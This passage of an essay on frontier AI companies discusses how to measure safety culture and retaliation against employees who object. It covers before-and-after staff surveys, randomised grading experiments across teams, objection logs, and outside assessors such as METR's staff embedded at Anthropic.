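Even if there were 50 frontier companies, a strong correlation between retention and safety ratings could be misleading, for example because a confounder raises both. The Anthropic founders' aim of building a safer company attracts people who believe in it and therefore stay, and it also makes the company more likely to write a detailed safety framework. Retention and safety ratings would then rise together even if neither affected the other.

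Poor results can also make companies stricter. Musk sent executives to look for underperformers at xAI when Grok was already behind. DeepMind's leaders tightened the rules on publishing after OpenAI had overtaken them with ChatGPT. If struggling companies become stricter, strict companies will have worse results on average, even if the strictness helps them recover.

Survey results also depend on who chooses to work at a company. Someone who joined DeepMind in 2016 to do open-ended science may be unhappy there now, while someone who joined in 2026 knew she would be working on a product. As the first group leaves and the second grows, a survey would show morale recovering even if managers had changed nothing. Comparing Meta's engineers with Anthropic's has the same problem, since each group chose its employer partly for its culture.

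Outsiders learn about only some incidents, and those are not a fair sample. AIWI has collected cases of insiders who raised concerns about AI and technology companies, including 6 people who gave their names and 16 who stayed anonymous, mostly by going to journalists. According to AIWI's summary of its findings, most had first complained internally and went outside after that failed. A company that fixes problems when employees report them would rarely appear in such a collection.

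The Future of Life Institute found no public record of retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and its reviewers disagreed about how to interpret this. As with the nurses in the hospitals Edmondson studied, a clean record can mean either that a company behaves well or that its employees don't dare to complain.

### Better ways to find out

Surveying the same company before and after a change would remove many of these problems. DeepMind's change of leadership in August 2026 would have been a good opportunity. Suppose 72% of its staff had said in June that they could raise safety concerns without fear, and 64% had said so in December, while the figure in another part of Google had fallen from 70% to 68%. If the two groups would otherwise have moved together, the new leadership would account for six points of the eight-point fall.

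Such a survey must start before anyone knows what will change, which means running it regularly. It also needs about 350 replies in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60%. The researchers should also follow up people who leave, because those who dislike a new boss most may leave before the second round, and counting only the remaining staff would then understate discontent. Google has surveyed its employees for years, so it may already have some of this information.

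The effect of ranking is easier to isolate by comparing teams within one company, since they share a chief executive, a share price and a strategy. A company with 40 research teams could randomly choose 20 to keep its forced distribution for a year and let the managers of the other 20 grade freely. There are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 teams from 40, so luck would be a very poor explanation for a large difference between the two groups. The company could then compare how often people in each group review each other's work, how many resign, and how quickly they report faults that testers have planted.

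Meta may have created something similar by accident in 2025, when it set its quota of low ratings for teams of 150 or more. Teams slightly below that size should otherwise resemble those slightly above it, so any sudden difference in resignations or bug reports at 150 would probably come from the quota. This comparison would work only if Meta has enough teams near that size and doesn't combine the smaller ones into larger groups for grading.

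Comparing teams within a company can't test the effect of its chief executive, because all the teams have the same one. People in ranked teams may also hear that their colleagues in unranked teams are happier.

To learn whether dissent affects a company's decisions, researchers could follow each objection from the day an employee records it. They would note what she wanted to change, who decided and what the company did. Independent engineers who didn't know her name or the outcome would judge whether her concern was sound. Companies could then compare how often they act on sound objections and on weak ones.

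The same records could show whether speaking up lowers an employee's performance ranking. Researchers would compare an objector's next performance grade with the grades of colleagues who had similar performance records before the objection. If the objectors' grades fell noticeably further, that would be direct evidence of the penalty for speaking up that several theories predict. The log contains only concerns that people were willing to raise, so researchers would also need to ask staff anonymously whether they had kept a safety concern to themselves in the past six months.

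No company is known to measure how well its reporting systems work or to watch for retaliation in the year after an investigation. All nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index scored zero on both, though a zero can also mean that the company hasn't published anything on the subject.

### What outside assessors can see

Outsiders could run such studies better than managers, because employees have less to fear from them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (January 2026) argue that auditors should examine whole companies rather than just their models. They want auditors to read records of how decisions were made, interview staff and periodically examine safety culture in depth. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

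Outside reviews in early 2026 were much narrower. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026) examines Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risks of AI that automates research. METR reports that its evidence included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Reviewers can use such documents to check an argument about a model, but not to find out whether junior engineers are afraid of their managers.

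Independent evaluators' access improved considerably in the autumn. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. At OpenAI, each group of embedded assessors works within an agreed scope.

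Of the possible studies, this access comes closest to allowing one that follows objections, especially at Anthropic. Someone who can read internal discussions and talk to colleagues could trace a concern about a model from the first message to the release decision. At OpenAI, this would depend on whether a group's scope covers that decision. At both companies, the assessors would probably see objections made openly more easily than those sent through a confidential hotline.

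Surveying staff before and after a change would require the company's permission and a list of everyone to invite. METR's staff could talk informally to many people at Anthropic, but those people would be no more representative than AIWI's volunteers. Comparing teams under different grading rules would require performance grades and resignation records, which an ordinary employee can't see. Only executives could randomly assign teams to different rules. Neither company has publicly offered assessors personnel records or control over a staff survey.

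The assessors' main job is to find dangers in the models and in the systems that control them, which could easily take all of six people's time. Some employees may also hesitate to confide in them after OpenAI's October dismissals, one of which involved communications with METR. A written promise that no one will lose a job for answering an assessor's questions would help. With little extra work, Anthropic and OpenAI could also add to the existing arrangements a short anonymous survey that the assessors run every six months and a log of safety objections with the names removed.
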